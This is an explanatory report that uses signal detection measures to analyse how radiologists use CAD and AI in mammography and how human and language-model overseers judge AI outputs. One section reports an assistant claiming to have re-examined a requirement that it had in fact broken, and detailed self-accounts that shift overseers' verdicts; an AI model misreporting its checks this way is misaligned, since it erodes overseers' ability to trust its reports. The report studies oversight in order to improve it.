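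Radiologists sometimes defer less to an AI than to a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared how second radiologists reviewed first readings by an AI and by a colleague. When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. But second readers also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly found. Both H and F may therefore have been higher for the AI, which would mean a lower criterion but not necessarily better discrimination. The judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues also leaned towards believing human consultants but not AI ones.

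## Mammography with computer aids: what whole-programme results can show

Large studies of breast screening rarely record whether a radiologist accepted or overruled the computer on a particular mammogram. They report how many cancers the radiologists and the computer found together, and how many healthy women they recalled for further tests. We can still calculate d' and c from these rates, but only with disease as the signal. In this section, H is the share of cancers found, F is the share of healthy women recalled (one minus specificity), and a positive c means a tendency not to recall.

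### How radiology came to rely on ROC curves

In the 1940s, American researchers tried to find the best X-ray technique for tuberculosis screening. Readers disagreed with one another, and with their own earlier readings, so often that the techniques were hard to rank. In 1960 the radiologist Lee Lusted plotted missed cases against false alarms from such studies. Readers who missed fewer diseased patients tended to raise more false alarms, so part of the disagreement came from differences in their thresholds. An ROC curve covers every threshold, so it allowed a fairer comparison of techniques. In 1982 James Hanley and Barbara McNeil popularised the area under the ROC curve (AUC) among radiologists.

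Disagreement between readers also led to the multi-reader, multi-case study, the design radiology now uses to test most new aids. Several radiologists each read the same set of images with and without the aid, usually weeks apart and in a varied order, and rate how likely disease is. The researchers calculate each radiologist's AUC with the aid and without it, then average the differences across radiologists.

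Its uncertainty has two main sources. Another group of radiologists might have gained more or less from the aid, and another set of images might have suited it better or worse. With R readers and N cases,

variance of the average gain = V(readers)/R + V(cases)/N

where V(readers) is the variance of the gain between readers and V(cases) is its variance between cases. (Full models add a noise term that shrinks as either number grows.) Suppose six radiologists gain 0.03 in AUC on average, their individual gains have a standard deviation of 0.03, and the choice of cases contributes a standard error of 0.012. Counting only the cases gives a 95% interval of 0.006 to 0.054, which looks like a reliable improvement. Counting the readers too gives −0.004 to 0.064. With 24 readers the interval would be 0.004 to 0.056, but no number of readers could make it narrower than the first one (own calculation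 from invented figures). Donald Dorfman, Kevin Berbaum and Charles Metz published the first widely used method for counting both sources in 1992. In oversight experiments, resampling both overseers and items serves the same purpose.

*Dual-energy contrast-enhanced digital mammography* is a typical example, although it tested an extra type of image rather than a computer aid. Six radiologists assessed 148 breast lesions with and without the extra images. All six did better with them, and the average AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.87, but the p-value was 0.045, just under 0.05. Because all six assessed the same lesions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

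*ESR Essentials*, a guide from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a multi-reader study of a modern AI system. With the AI, AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89, the detection rate from 83% to 86% and specificity from 77% to 79%. With disease as the signal, d' rose from 1.69 to 1.89, while c changed little, from −0.11 to −0.14 (own calculation; the guide gives no trial counts, so there are no confidence intervals). The AI improved the readings rather than only making radiologists readier to report cancer.

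Radiologists may read these test sets differently from the images they see at work, where cancer is rare and patients depend on the verdict. The same guide reports that AI alone had a higher AUC than radiologists in reader studies (0.87 against 0.81 on digital mammograms), but matched them in comparisons with their original readings from real screening.

### Did the older software improve reading?

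A higher detection rate alone is not enough to judge CAD by. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without CAD. Of these, 31 were from women whose cancer was found only after a radiologist had read the mammogram as normal. CAD raised detection from 32% to 42%. With it, 17 of the 19 radiologists found more cancers, and all 19 recalled more women.

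Researchers next used data from ordinary practice, comparing results before and after seven of 43 mammography facilities in three American regions adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) later examined 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 American radiologists between 2003 and 2009. About four-fifths of the mammograms were read with CAD.

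| Setting | CAD | Cancers detected | Healthy women recalled | d' (95% interval) | c (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, 19 radiologists | No | 190/589 | 287/1,691 | 0.49 (0.37 to 0.62) | 0.71 (0.64 to 0.77) |
| | Yes | 248/589 | 405/1,691 | 0.51 (0.39 to 0.63) | 0.45 (0.39 to 0.51) |
| Seven facilities | Before | 80.4% of 438 | 9.8% of 84,462 | 2.15 (2.01 to 2.28) | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.29) |
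| | After | 84.0% of 156 | 12.8% of 31,030 | 2.13 (1.89 to 2.37) | 0.07 (−0.05 to 0.19) |
| Lehman and colleagues | No | 558/639 | 11,143/129,168 | 2.51 (2.38 to 2.63) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| | Yes | 2,145/2,520 | 48,942/493,298 | 2.33 (2.27 to 2.39) | 0.12 (0.09 to 0.15) |

(Own calculation of d' and c. The intervals treat verdicts as independent. In the test set, 19 people read the same 31 cancers, so the intervals there are probably too narrow.)

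In the test set, CAD lowered the threshold but had no detectable effect on discrimination. The change in d' was 0.01 (−0.16 to 0.19), while c fell by 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34). d' was low because a radiologist had already passed every cancer in the set as normal.

The seven facilities show the same pattern. After adopting CAD, their radiologists found a larger share of cancers but also recalled about 30% more healthy women. At their earlier d' of 2.15, recalling that many more healthy women without any software should have let them detect 84.4% of cancers (own calculation), and with CAD they detected 84.0%. The researchers estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found.

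They also concluded that CAD had made reading less accurate, because the adjusted AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. If the two bell curves are equally wide, that is a fall in d' of 0.38. This is outside the interval for the change in d' based on the before-and-after figures (−0.02, interval −0.29 to 0.25, own calculation). The AUC model also included the 36 facilities that never used CAD, so it compared partly different radiologists and patients, and only 156 women with cancer had a mammogram read with CAD. The evidence that CAD lowered the threshold is much better than the evidence that it worsened discrimination.

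A larger follow-up by the same lead researcher, summarised in NEJM Clinician, covered 90 facilities and 1.6 million mammograms. At facilities that adopted CAD, specificity fell only from 91.9% to 91.4% and the detection rate did not change. This means d' fell by 0.03 and c by 0.02 (own calculation). The large increase in recalls at the first seven facilities was therefore not typical.

In the data of Lehman and colleagues, the threshold was the same with and without CAD, but d' was 0.18 lower with CAD (0.04 to 0.32). Some of this gap comes from differences between the radiologists and patients in the two groups. After adjustment, the published rates are 85.3% detection and 91.6% specificity with CAD, against 87.3% and 91.4% without. The gap in d' then shrinks to 0.08 (−0.08 to 0.23; own calculation from the published intervals, treated as independent). However, accuracy was significantly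 lower with CAD in their ROC model, which let each radiologist have a different threshold. Over the range of false-positive rates observed among the radiologists, the area under the curve was 0.84 with CAD and 0.88 without.

The most worrying result concerns the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. They detected 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it, and their specificity was 90.7% with CAD and 89.6% without. With CAD, d' was therefore 0.23 lower (−0.01 to 0.47) and c was 0.18 higher (0.06 to 0.30, own calculation on the same basis). A stricter threshold alone cannot explain this. If the radiologists had missed the extra cancers only because they demanded more evidence, they would have recalled 6% of healthy women, not 9.3%.

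Radiologists' deference to the absence of CAD marks could explain this result. Lehman and colleagues point to an earlier reader study in which radiologists were less likely to report visible, non-calcified lesions that CAD had left unmarked. They also advise caution about their result because it comes from a subgroup. These radiologists often used CAD at one workplace and not at another, so the women screened and the machines used may have differed between workplaces.

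Radiologists cannot have deferred much to the marks themselves. In the test set, CAD marked something on 82% of the healthy cases, but radiologists recalled only 24% of them. Even if every one of those recalls involved a marked case, radiologists dismissed the marks on at least 71% of the marked healthy cases (own calculation). When software marks nearly everything, its users learn to dismiss marks, and they may also see an unmarked image as unusually safe.

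### The Swedish trial of AI-supported screening

The best evidence on modern AI comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, counting as missed any cancer that emerged between screenings or within two years of the last one. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups (p = 0.88). In the interim analysis that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, the false-positive rate was likewise 1.5% in both groups.

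The ASCO Post gives group sizes of 53,043 with AI and 52,872 without it. Together with the published rates, these imply that screening with AI found about 338 cancers and missed about 82, while screening without it found about 262 and missed about 93.

| Arrangement | H | F | d' (95% interval) | c (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 262/355 | 1.5% | 2.81 (2.66 to 2.95) | 0.77 (0.69 to 0.84) |
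| AI-supported screening | 338/420 | 1.5% | 3.03 (2.89 to 3.17) | 0.66 (0.59 to 0.73) |

(Own calculation from the reconstructed counts.)

The gain in d' is 0.22 (0.02 to 0.42). Rounding in the specificity figures could change it by at most about 0.03. Unlike CAD at the seven American facilities, the Swedish arrangement found more cancers without recalling more healthy women, so a lower threshold cannot explain the improvement. The fall in c reflects a shift in the midpoint between the curves and does not mean that anyone became more willing to recall women.

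The true gain may be larger. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Some cancers in the standard group probably remained hidden throughout the follow-up, and the calculation counts those women as healthy. If that group had as many cancers per woman as the AI group, its detection rate was 63% and the gain in d' was 0.54 (own calculation). Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so not every detection is necessarily a benefit. But *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that most of them were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and describes this as a sign of clinical benefit.

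The gain, whatever its size, can only be credited to the whole arrangement, because the trial changed several things at once. The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Lund University explains that the AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. The new arrangement cut the reading workload by 44%. Radiologists may have discriminated better because of the marks, or because second readings went to the women who most needed them. Or they may have read no better than before and followed an accurate AI.

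The detection rate cannot distinguish between these possibilities. In the next table, the AI gives 360 of the 420 cancers a high score and the other 60 a low score.

| Radiologists | High-scoring cancers recalled | Low-scoring cancers recalled | All cancers recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrule a low score | 338/360 | 0/60 | 338/420 |
| Often overrule a low score | 290/360 | 48/60 | 338/420 |

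(Invented split of the reconstructed total.)

Both groups of radiologists would produce the trial's published result. The first group never corrects the AI when it misses a cancer, while the second does so 80% of the time. If the AI got worse after a software update, or were used on a population where it performed badly, only the second group would offer much protection.

Other trials changed the reading arrangement differently. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* compared one reader using CAD with two readers without it, and concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers. This trial also changed both the software and the number of readers. The ScreenTrustCAD study, in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, hid the AI's results from the two radiologists during their initial readings. A case with a high enough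 AI score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The radiologists therefore could not defer to the AI in the first two readings, but deference could still affect the conference.

### Separating skill from threshold without a test set

Radiologists who work together often report disease at very different rates. In 2022 the economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu showed how hospital records can help separate differences in skill from differences in threshold. They studied pneumonia diagnoses from chest X-rays in the US Veterans Health Administration, where the radiologist who reads a given X-ray depends largely on who is on duty. Patients are therefore assigned almost at random, and each radiologist sees a similar mix of them.

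Their test compares the number of patients radiologists diagnose with the number of cases they miss. A miss is discovered when a patient sent home without a diagnosis returns with pneumonia. If all radiologists had the same skill, they would be on one ROC curve, and those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. The following radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia.

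| Radiologist | Patients diagnosed | Cases of pneumonia missed |
|---|---|---|
| d' = 2, c = 0.5 | 129 | 31 |
| d' = 2, c = 0 | 227 | 16 |
| d' = 1, c = 0.3 | 249 | 42 |

(Own calculation from invented values.)

The second radiologist diagnoses more patients than the first and misses fewer cases, as would happen with a lower threshold. The third diagnoses the most patients but also misses the most cases, which is possible only if that radiologist is less skilled. In the real data, radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases, so thresholds alone could not explain the differences between them.

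Chan, Gentzkow and Yu then fitted a model that gave each radiologist both a skill and a threshold. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions. Less skilled radiologists also set lower thresholds, which makes sense if they consider a missed case worse than a false alarm and know they are likely to miss some. The 39% depends on the model's assumptions about how the evidence is distributed, but the simpler test assumes only that radiologists see similar patients and that their misses are equally likely to be discovered.

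An organisation that assigns AI outputs to overseers at random could run the same test, using errors found after an overseer has accepted an output. A low rejection rate alone would not show that an overseer is deferential. If overseers who reject less also let fewer errors through, they are better at finding errors, and urging them to reject more could do harm.

### Who gains from the AI

An average benefit also hides differences between readers. Researchers examined these differences in the records of 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. They measured each radiologist's error as the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' consensus, on a scale from 0 to 100 points. Across 15 findings, the AI's effect ranged from a 1.4-point reduction in error for one radiologist to a 1.3-point increase for another. Without AI, the radiologists'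 average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

Neither a radiologist's background (experience, specialism and past use of AI tools) nor their accuracy without AI predicted who would benefit. When the researchers measured skill and benefit on the same cases, weaker radiologists seemed to gain significantly more from AI, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate cases for the two measurements. Using the same cases can exaggerate weaker radiologists' gains, because a radiologist who happens to do badly on some unaided cases will usually do better on them next time, with or without help. Anyone testing which overseers benefit from an aid should therefore measure skill and benefit on separate cases.

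Averaged over the findings, the detection rate rose by between 1.9 and 11.8 percentage points depending on the radiologist, while the change in specificity ranged from a fall of 4.0 points to a rise of 3.1. The same gain in detection can therefore accompany a lower or a higher d'. For example, a hypothetical radiologist with 60% detection and 95% specificity has a d' of 1.90. If AI raises detection by seven points, d' falls to 1.78 if specificity drops by four points, but rises to 2.49 if specificity increases by three (own calculation).

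The quality of the AI's estimate mattered more than anything known about the radiologist. When the estimate was within 20 points of the truth, radiologists' errors shrank by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their errors grew by 17 points, though this figure comes from only 371 readings. Estimates that were 20 to 60 points too high made radiologists less accurate, but estimates that were too low by the same amount made them slightly more accurate. This may be because radiologists began with probabilities that were too high, so even a mistaken low estimate moved them closer to the truth. Following wrong advice therefore does not always make readers less accurate, and researchers studying deference have to record what readers would have said without the advice.

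### What a study must report

To calculate deference from a published study of radiologists using AI, a reader needs the following.

- **Eight counts with the AI visible.** There is one for each combination of patient, AI output and reader's verdict. Percentages are enough for d' and c, but confidence intervals also require the counts.
- **The same eight counts with the AI hidden.** These give the unaided gap to subtract from the aided one. Researchers can obtain them by running the AI without showing its output.
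- **The AI's output as readers saw it.** If the AI gives a score or a probability, the study needs to state which values count as a flag. The researchers should choose the cutoff before they see the results.
- **Each reader's own verdict.** A consensus conference can correct a reader's deference or add to it, so a final recall decision does not show what the individual did.
- **How the researchers established who was ill.** They should give the length of follow-up and say whether the AI influenced which patients had further tests. If a flag leads to a biopsy and a clearance does not, some of the AI's wrong clearances will go down as correct.
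- **Results for each reader and each case.** Anonymous records allow others to estimate individual thresholds and to count both sources of uncertainty. Confidence ratings, where readers gave them, make it possible to draw the ROC curve.
- **What readers knew and in what order they worked.** This includes the AI's error rate, the share of patients with the disease, and whether the aided readings always came last.

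A trial like the Swedish one routinely produces much of this, because the AI scores every mammogram in the AI group and the radiologists record a decision on each. Researchers could get the hidden-AI counts by running the software on the control group's stored images after the radiologists had read them.

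## Setting the threshold and choosing a remedy

An overseer may be right to lean towards acceptance, because the best threshold depends on how rare errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### How much deference is right

An overseer should reject an output when accepting it would cost more on average. Let x be the output's suspicion, measured from the midpoint between the two peaks. At that point the wrong-output curve is exp(d' × x) times as high as the right-output curve. Multiplying this ratio by the overall odds of an error gives the odds that this particular output is wrong. Rejection pays when those odds exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, which happens when x is above

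c* = ln(β) / d'

β = (share right / share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

When costs are equal, this is the earlier formula for the threshold that maximizes accuracy. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* applies that version to the contingent-criterion model, with a separate threshold for each output of an automated aid. If a model's reported confidence is trustworthy, an overseer can likewise adjust its threshold for each answer.

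Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong. The table shows the ideal criterion and the share of errors an ideal overseer would catch under two weightings of misses against false alarms.

| d' | c*, equal costs | Errors caught | c*, a miss costs ten times as much | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 | 0.7% | 0.64 | 44% |
| 2 | 1.47 | 32% | 0.32 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 70% | 0.21 | 90% |

(Own calculation.)

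With a d' of 1, and if missing an error is as bad as rejecting a right output, the ideal overseer accepts almost everything. If 5,000 of 100,000 outputs are wrong, it would catch 36 errors and reject 27 right outputs, making only nine fewer mistakes than if it had accepted everything.

We should therefore compare a measured c with c* rather than with zero. The "agreeable" judge at the limits reported by Jain and colleagues had a d' of 1.08 and a c of 1.21, and 7.6% of the feedback it saw was invalid. If both kinds of error were equally bad, its c* would be 2.3, so the judge was too strict.

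Equal costs are rarely realistic, and often nobody has stated the costs. In that case we can turn the formula round and ask which costs would justify the threshold:

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (share right / share wrong) × exp(−d' × c)

The judge at the limits behaved as if a miss were 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm (2.9 to 3.8), and Gemini 2.5 Pro as if it were 7.5 times as bad (7.2 to 7.8; own calculation, treating verdicts as independent). A developer can more easily decide which ratio is closer to the truth than whether a c of 1.21 is too high.

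### People miss more when errors are rare

People become more accepting when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion moved towards "absent" by 1.80 standard deviations (1.46 to 2.14), while d' changed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which was not significant. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, so 1.80 may be too high. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

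Radiologists show the same pattern at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months, which kept cancers at about 1% of cases. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half had cancer.

| Setting | Cancers found | Healthy cases recalled | d' (95% interval) | c (95% interval) |
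|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, about 1% cancers | 70% | 20% | 1.37 (0.83 to 1.90) | 0.16 (−0.11 to 0.43) |
| Laboratory, 50% cancers | 88% | 27% | 1.79 (1.54 to 2.03) | −0.28 (−0.40 to −0.16) |

(Own calculation, with cancer as the signal. It assumes about 280 laboratory readings of each kind, after the researchers excluded cases that a radiologist had already seen in the clinic.)

The criterion, c, was 0.44 higher in the clinic (0.14 to 0.74). d' was 0.42 lower, but the interval for that difference includes zero (−1.01 to 0.17). The share of cancers was not the only difference between the two settings, because the radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their laboratory readings. The shift in c was small compared with the optimal shift given by the formula. For a reader with a d' of 1.6 whose relative weighting of misses and false alarms stays the same, a drop in the share of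 cancers from 50% to 1% should raise c by 2.9 (own calculation). Evans and colleagues say the effect is probably adaptive in most natural situations, though perhaps not in medical screening.

A shifted threshold may not fully explain the effect. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes much of it to people disengaging from the task. An overseer whose mind has wandered behaves much like one who copies, and copying lowers d' as well as raising c. The meta-analysis found no reliable fall in d', which suggests that lapses were not frequent in most of these experiments, although these were short compared with a working day.

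Feedback can make the problem worse. In the meta-analysis, the shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An organisation that tells its overseers each time an acceptance was correct may therefore be training them to accept. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks shift the other way and start counting more things as members of the rare category. Overseers of an improving model might likewise begin to reject outputs for trivial flaws.

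### What a threshold cannot supply

No threshold can make up for a lack of discrimination. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive how often a judge accepts a model's outputs. In terms of H and F, their equation is

acceptance rate = (1 − H) + (share right) × (H − F)

When H equals F, the last term is zero, so the acceptance rate is the same for a perfect model and a useless one. The table compares three overseers with the same criterion.

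| Overseer | Accepts, if the model is right 50% of the time | Accepts, if the model is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| d' = 0, c = 1 | 84% | 84% |
| d' = 1, c = 1 | 81% | 92% |
| d' = 2, c = 1 | 74% | 95% |

(Own calculation.)

Moving the first overseer's threshold changes the 84% but does not make the two columns differ. An organisation therefore could not use this overseer's rejections to detect that a model was getting worse.

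If H and F are known, for example from outputs that people have labelled, Lee and colleagues solve the equation for the model's true accuracy. This requires dividing by H − F, so the estimate becomes unstable as H approaches F and is undefined when they are equal.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real judge close to that point. When Mistral Large judged Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions, H − F was 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25). If Gemma's accuracy improved by ten percentage points, the judge's acceptance rate would rise by about one point (own calculation). The same judge had an H − F of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's biology answers, so an overseer that discriminates well on one model's outputs may not do so on another's. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, applying the same correction to both models made the better model look reliably worse.

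### Did only the criterion move?

Chen and colleagues audited five language-model overseers and found that false alarms rose from 39% to 60% as the assistant described its checks in more detail. In the most detailed version, the assistant went through every requirement and claimed to have re-examined one of them. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the requirement it broke. These rates come from the half of the 4,551 usable judgements in which no labels showed which restaurant each review described. In that half, d' stayed between 2.25 and 2.68, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the entire loss of accuracy came from the criterion.

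The criterion clearly moved, but there were too few misses to show that d' stayed the same (4, 3, 0 and 0 out of about 285 errors at each of the four levels of detail). A true miss rate as high as 1.3% is compatible with no misses in 285 trials. That rate would put d' at 1.98 with the most elaborate account, 0.45 below its starting value (own calculation). This limitation is clearer in the results for individual models.

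| Model | Account | H | F | d' (95% interval) | c (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 54/57 | 21/57 | 1.88 (1.27 to 2.50) | −0.61 (−0.92 to −0.30) |
| | Most elaborate | 57/57 | 33/57 | 2.19 (1.11 to 3.26) | −1.29 (−1.83 to −0.75) |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | None | 57/57 | 33/57 | 2.19 (1.11 to 3.26) | −1.29 (−1.83 to −0.75) |
| | Most elaborate | 57/57 | 55/57 | 0.66 (−0.51 to 1.84) | −2.05 (−2.64 to −1.46) |

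(Own calculation, with the log-linear correction. The counts are reconstructed from the published rates and criteria. Each model judged the same 19 items three times, so the true intervals are wider.)

Qwen's d' fell sharply under the correction that Chen and colleagues use, although Qwen missed no errors in either condition. The correction causes this fall. It sets z(H) to 2.38 for any overseer that catches all 57 errors, however easily it spots them, so each additional false alarm must lower d'. Qwen's true discrimination may not have changed.

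The overseers' stated reasons are more informative here than their verdicts. In 98% of hits, the overseer named the requirement the recommendation had broken. This share was about the same for every kind of account, so the overseers were not getting hits by rejecting recommendations indiscriminately.

Adding labels to the reviews reduced false alarms from 96% to 65% for Qwen and from 58% to 30% for Gemma when the account was most elaborate. Chen and colleagues treat this as a correction of the criterion. But about 60% of the false alarms without labels came with the complaint that the overseer could not tell which restaurant a review described, and the labels eliminated this complaint. A label is additional evidence, and false alarms fell while hits stayed near 100%, the pattern expected from better discrimination. Even with labels, more elaborate accounts still raised false alarms in the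 three open-weight models, but they had little effect on the two Claude models.

Whether the extra suspicion is worthwhile depends on how common errors are and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half the recommendations are wrong, a detailed account is worthwhile only when a miss is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If 5% were wrong, the ratio would have to exceed about 285. Both figures are based on four misses. Across the 95% interval for the miss rate without an account, the first figure ranges from 6 to 55 (own calculation).

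### A warning and a new display

Two experiments with people tested common remedies. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people sort images with advice from a supposed AI system that was wrong about 20% of the time. Some classified faces and objects as real or fake, and others learned to sort geometric shapes. The researchers told everyone that the AI was good but fallible, and they also told one group to stay cautious and that human intuition is a useful guide to the AI's errors.

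| Instruction | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d' (95% interval) | c (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | 1,657/3,070 | 1,704/12,050 | 1.17 (1.12 to 1.23) | 0.49 (0.46 to 0.51) |
| Stay cautious | 1,490/2,672 | 1,562/10,504 | 1.19 (1.13 to 1.24) | 0.45 (0.42 to 0.48) |

(Own calculation from the published counts. Each person gave 216 verdicts, so the true intervals are wider.)

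The warning changed neither measure noticeably. It lowered c by 0.04 (0.00 to 0.08), and even that small effect might disappear after accounting for repeated verdicts by the same people. Peters and Scharlau compare the warning to the disclaimers that chatbots display, but they also mention another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen throughout reduced reliance on wrong answers.

A stronger warning would probably have done harm. With 20% of the advice wrong, both kinds of error weighted equally and a d' of 1.18, the optimal criterion c* is 1.16. Both groups were therefore already too reluctant to accept advice, although judged against a c of zero they would look deferential and in need of a warning. Together they got 79.3% of their answers right, while following every piece of advice would have given 79.7%. With the optimal criterion and the same d', they would have reached about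 82% (own calculation).

Reported trust does not reveal the threshold either. When the advice got worse midway through the experiment, people said they trusted it less. When the advice improved, their performance returned to its earlier level, but their reported trust did not recover.

The other experiment changed the display. Braun, Greve and colleagues (2022), in *Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue*, asked 187 people to check details that an AI system had copied from CVs. People again missed more errors when errors were rarer, finding 93.8% when 40% of the details were wrong but only 87.7% when 10% were wrong. Colouring the source of each detail and showing the AI's certainty raised the share of errors found from 88.1% to 93.2%. Showing a few details at a time had no significant effect overall, but it seemed to help when errors were rare (90.6% against 84.4%).

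Braun and colleagues define performance as the share of errors found, so a person who marked every detail as wrong would have scored 100%. The rise from 88.1% to 93.2% is a gain of 0.31 in z(H). If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, d' also rose by 0.31. If the false-alarm rate rose by the same amount in z units, for example from 5% to 9%, only the threshold moved (own calculation). Better discrimination is plausible, since colours make the comparison easier and the display showed low certainty only for wrong details. But people could then have found the errors from the certainty figure alone, without checking the CV. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* later reported that both the information given before a similar task and the design of the information during it affected how well people detected errors.

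### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

Correcting only d' or only c may achieve little if both need correcting. Suppose a model gives 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. The overseer starts with a d' of 1 and a c of 2.

| Remedy | d' | c | Errors caught | Right outputs rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 472 |
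| Better threshold | 1 | 0.64 | 22 | 120 | 399 |
| Better discrimination | 2 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 422 |
| Both | 2 | 0.32 | 38 | 89 | 213 |

(Own calculation. The unit of cost is one false alarm.)

Doubling d' while leaving c unchanged helps less than moving the threshold alone. A team that bought a stronger overseer but left it just as deferential might conclude that it had wasted its money.

If a language model provides token probabilities, the simplest way to change its threshold is to choose a new cutoff using labelled examples. When the overseers are people, an organisation can recheck the outputs they accepted with low confidence. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold, and nobody has to change their habits. Payoffs can also move the threshold. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the rare-target effect.

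Another approach is to make errors seem more common. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of trials with common targets and feedback. False alarms also rose, as they would with a lower threshold.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, scattered known targets through the task instead, as airports do when they project images of weapons into scanned luggage. People found more of the real targets, and false alarms did not rise significantly. Becker and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to better discrimination rather than a change in criterion. The false-alarm result is weak evidence for this on its own, because false alarms averaged only about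 1%. A lower threshold that raised hits from 60% to 70% would have raised false alarms only from 1.1% to 2.2% (own calculation). Their eye-tracking data are stronger evidence. Known targets drew people's gaze towards items that resembled them but did not change the decision criterion.

The benefit was largely limited to targets like the planted ones, so planted errors in oversight may improve detection of only the kinds of mistake they imitate. They may also add little to what a second reader provides. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over double screening.

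To raise d', the overseer needs better evidence or help from someone who can see what it misses. A label on each review is a cheap example of the former, and a critic in debate can be an example of the latter. A simple flag from a second system adds less, as the limits that Meyer and Kuchar calculated for readers with an aid suggest. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* quotes their approximation for the best possible result:

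combined d' = √(a² + b² − 0.3ab)

where a and b are the d' values of the overseer and the flagging system. An overseer with a d' of 1 and a system with a d' of 2 reach 2.10 together (own calculation), hardly more than the system alone.

| Finding | Remedies to try | Sign that the remedy worked |
|---|---|---|
| c well above c* | State the error rate and costs, reward caught errors, lower the cutoff, recheck hesitant acceptances | H and F both rise, and d' stays the same |
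| c well below c* | State the error rate and costs, raise the cutoff, shorten the model's account of its checks | H and F both fall, and d' stays the same |
| Low d', although the overseer reads everything | Label and link the evidence, add a critic, use a stronger overseer | H rises without F, or F falls without H |
| Overseer accepts obvious planted errors | Reduce the workload, reward caught errors, ask for details that only a reader would know | Overseer rejects nearly all obvious planted errors |
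| Misses rise as errors become rarer | Mix in known errors that resemble the real ones, shorten sessions | H rises on real errors as well as planted ones |
| d' below zero | Stop using the verdicts, find out what makes wrong outputs convincing | d' is reliably above zero on new outputs |

Some of these remedies, such as shorter sessions and lighter workloads, follow from the diagnosis but were not directly tested in the experiments above. After applying any remedy, a team should measure H and F again on outputs from the current model. Updating the model also changes the target threshold. If a new version cuts errors from 5% to 1% and the costs stay the same, c* for an overseer with a d' of 1 rises by 1.65 (own calculation), and a threshold that suited the old version will reject too many right answers from the new one.
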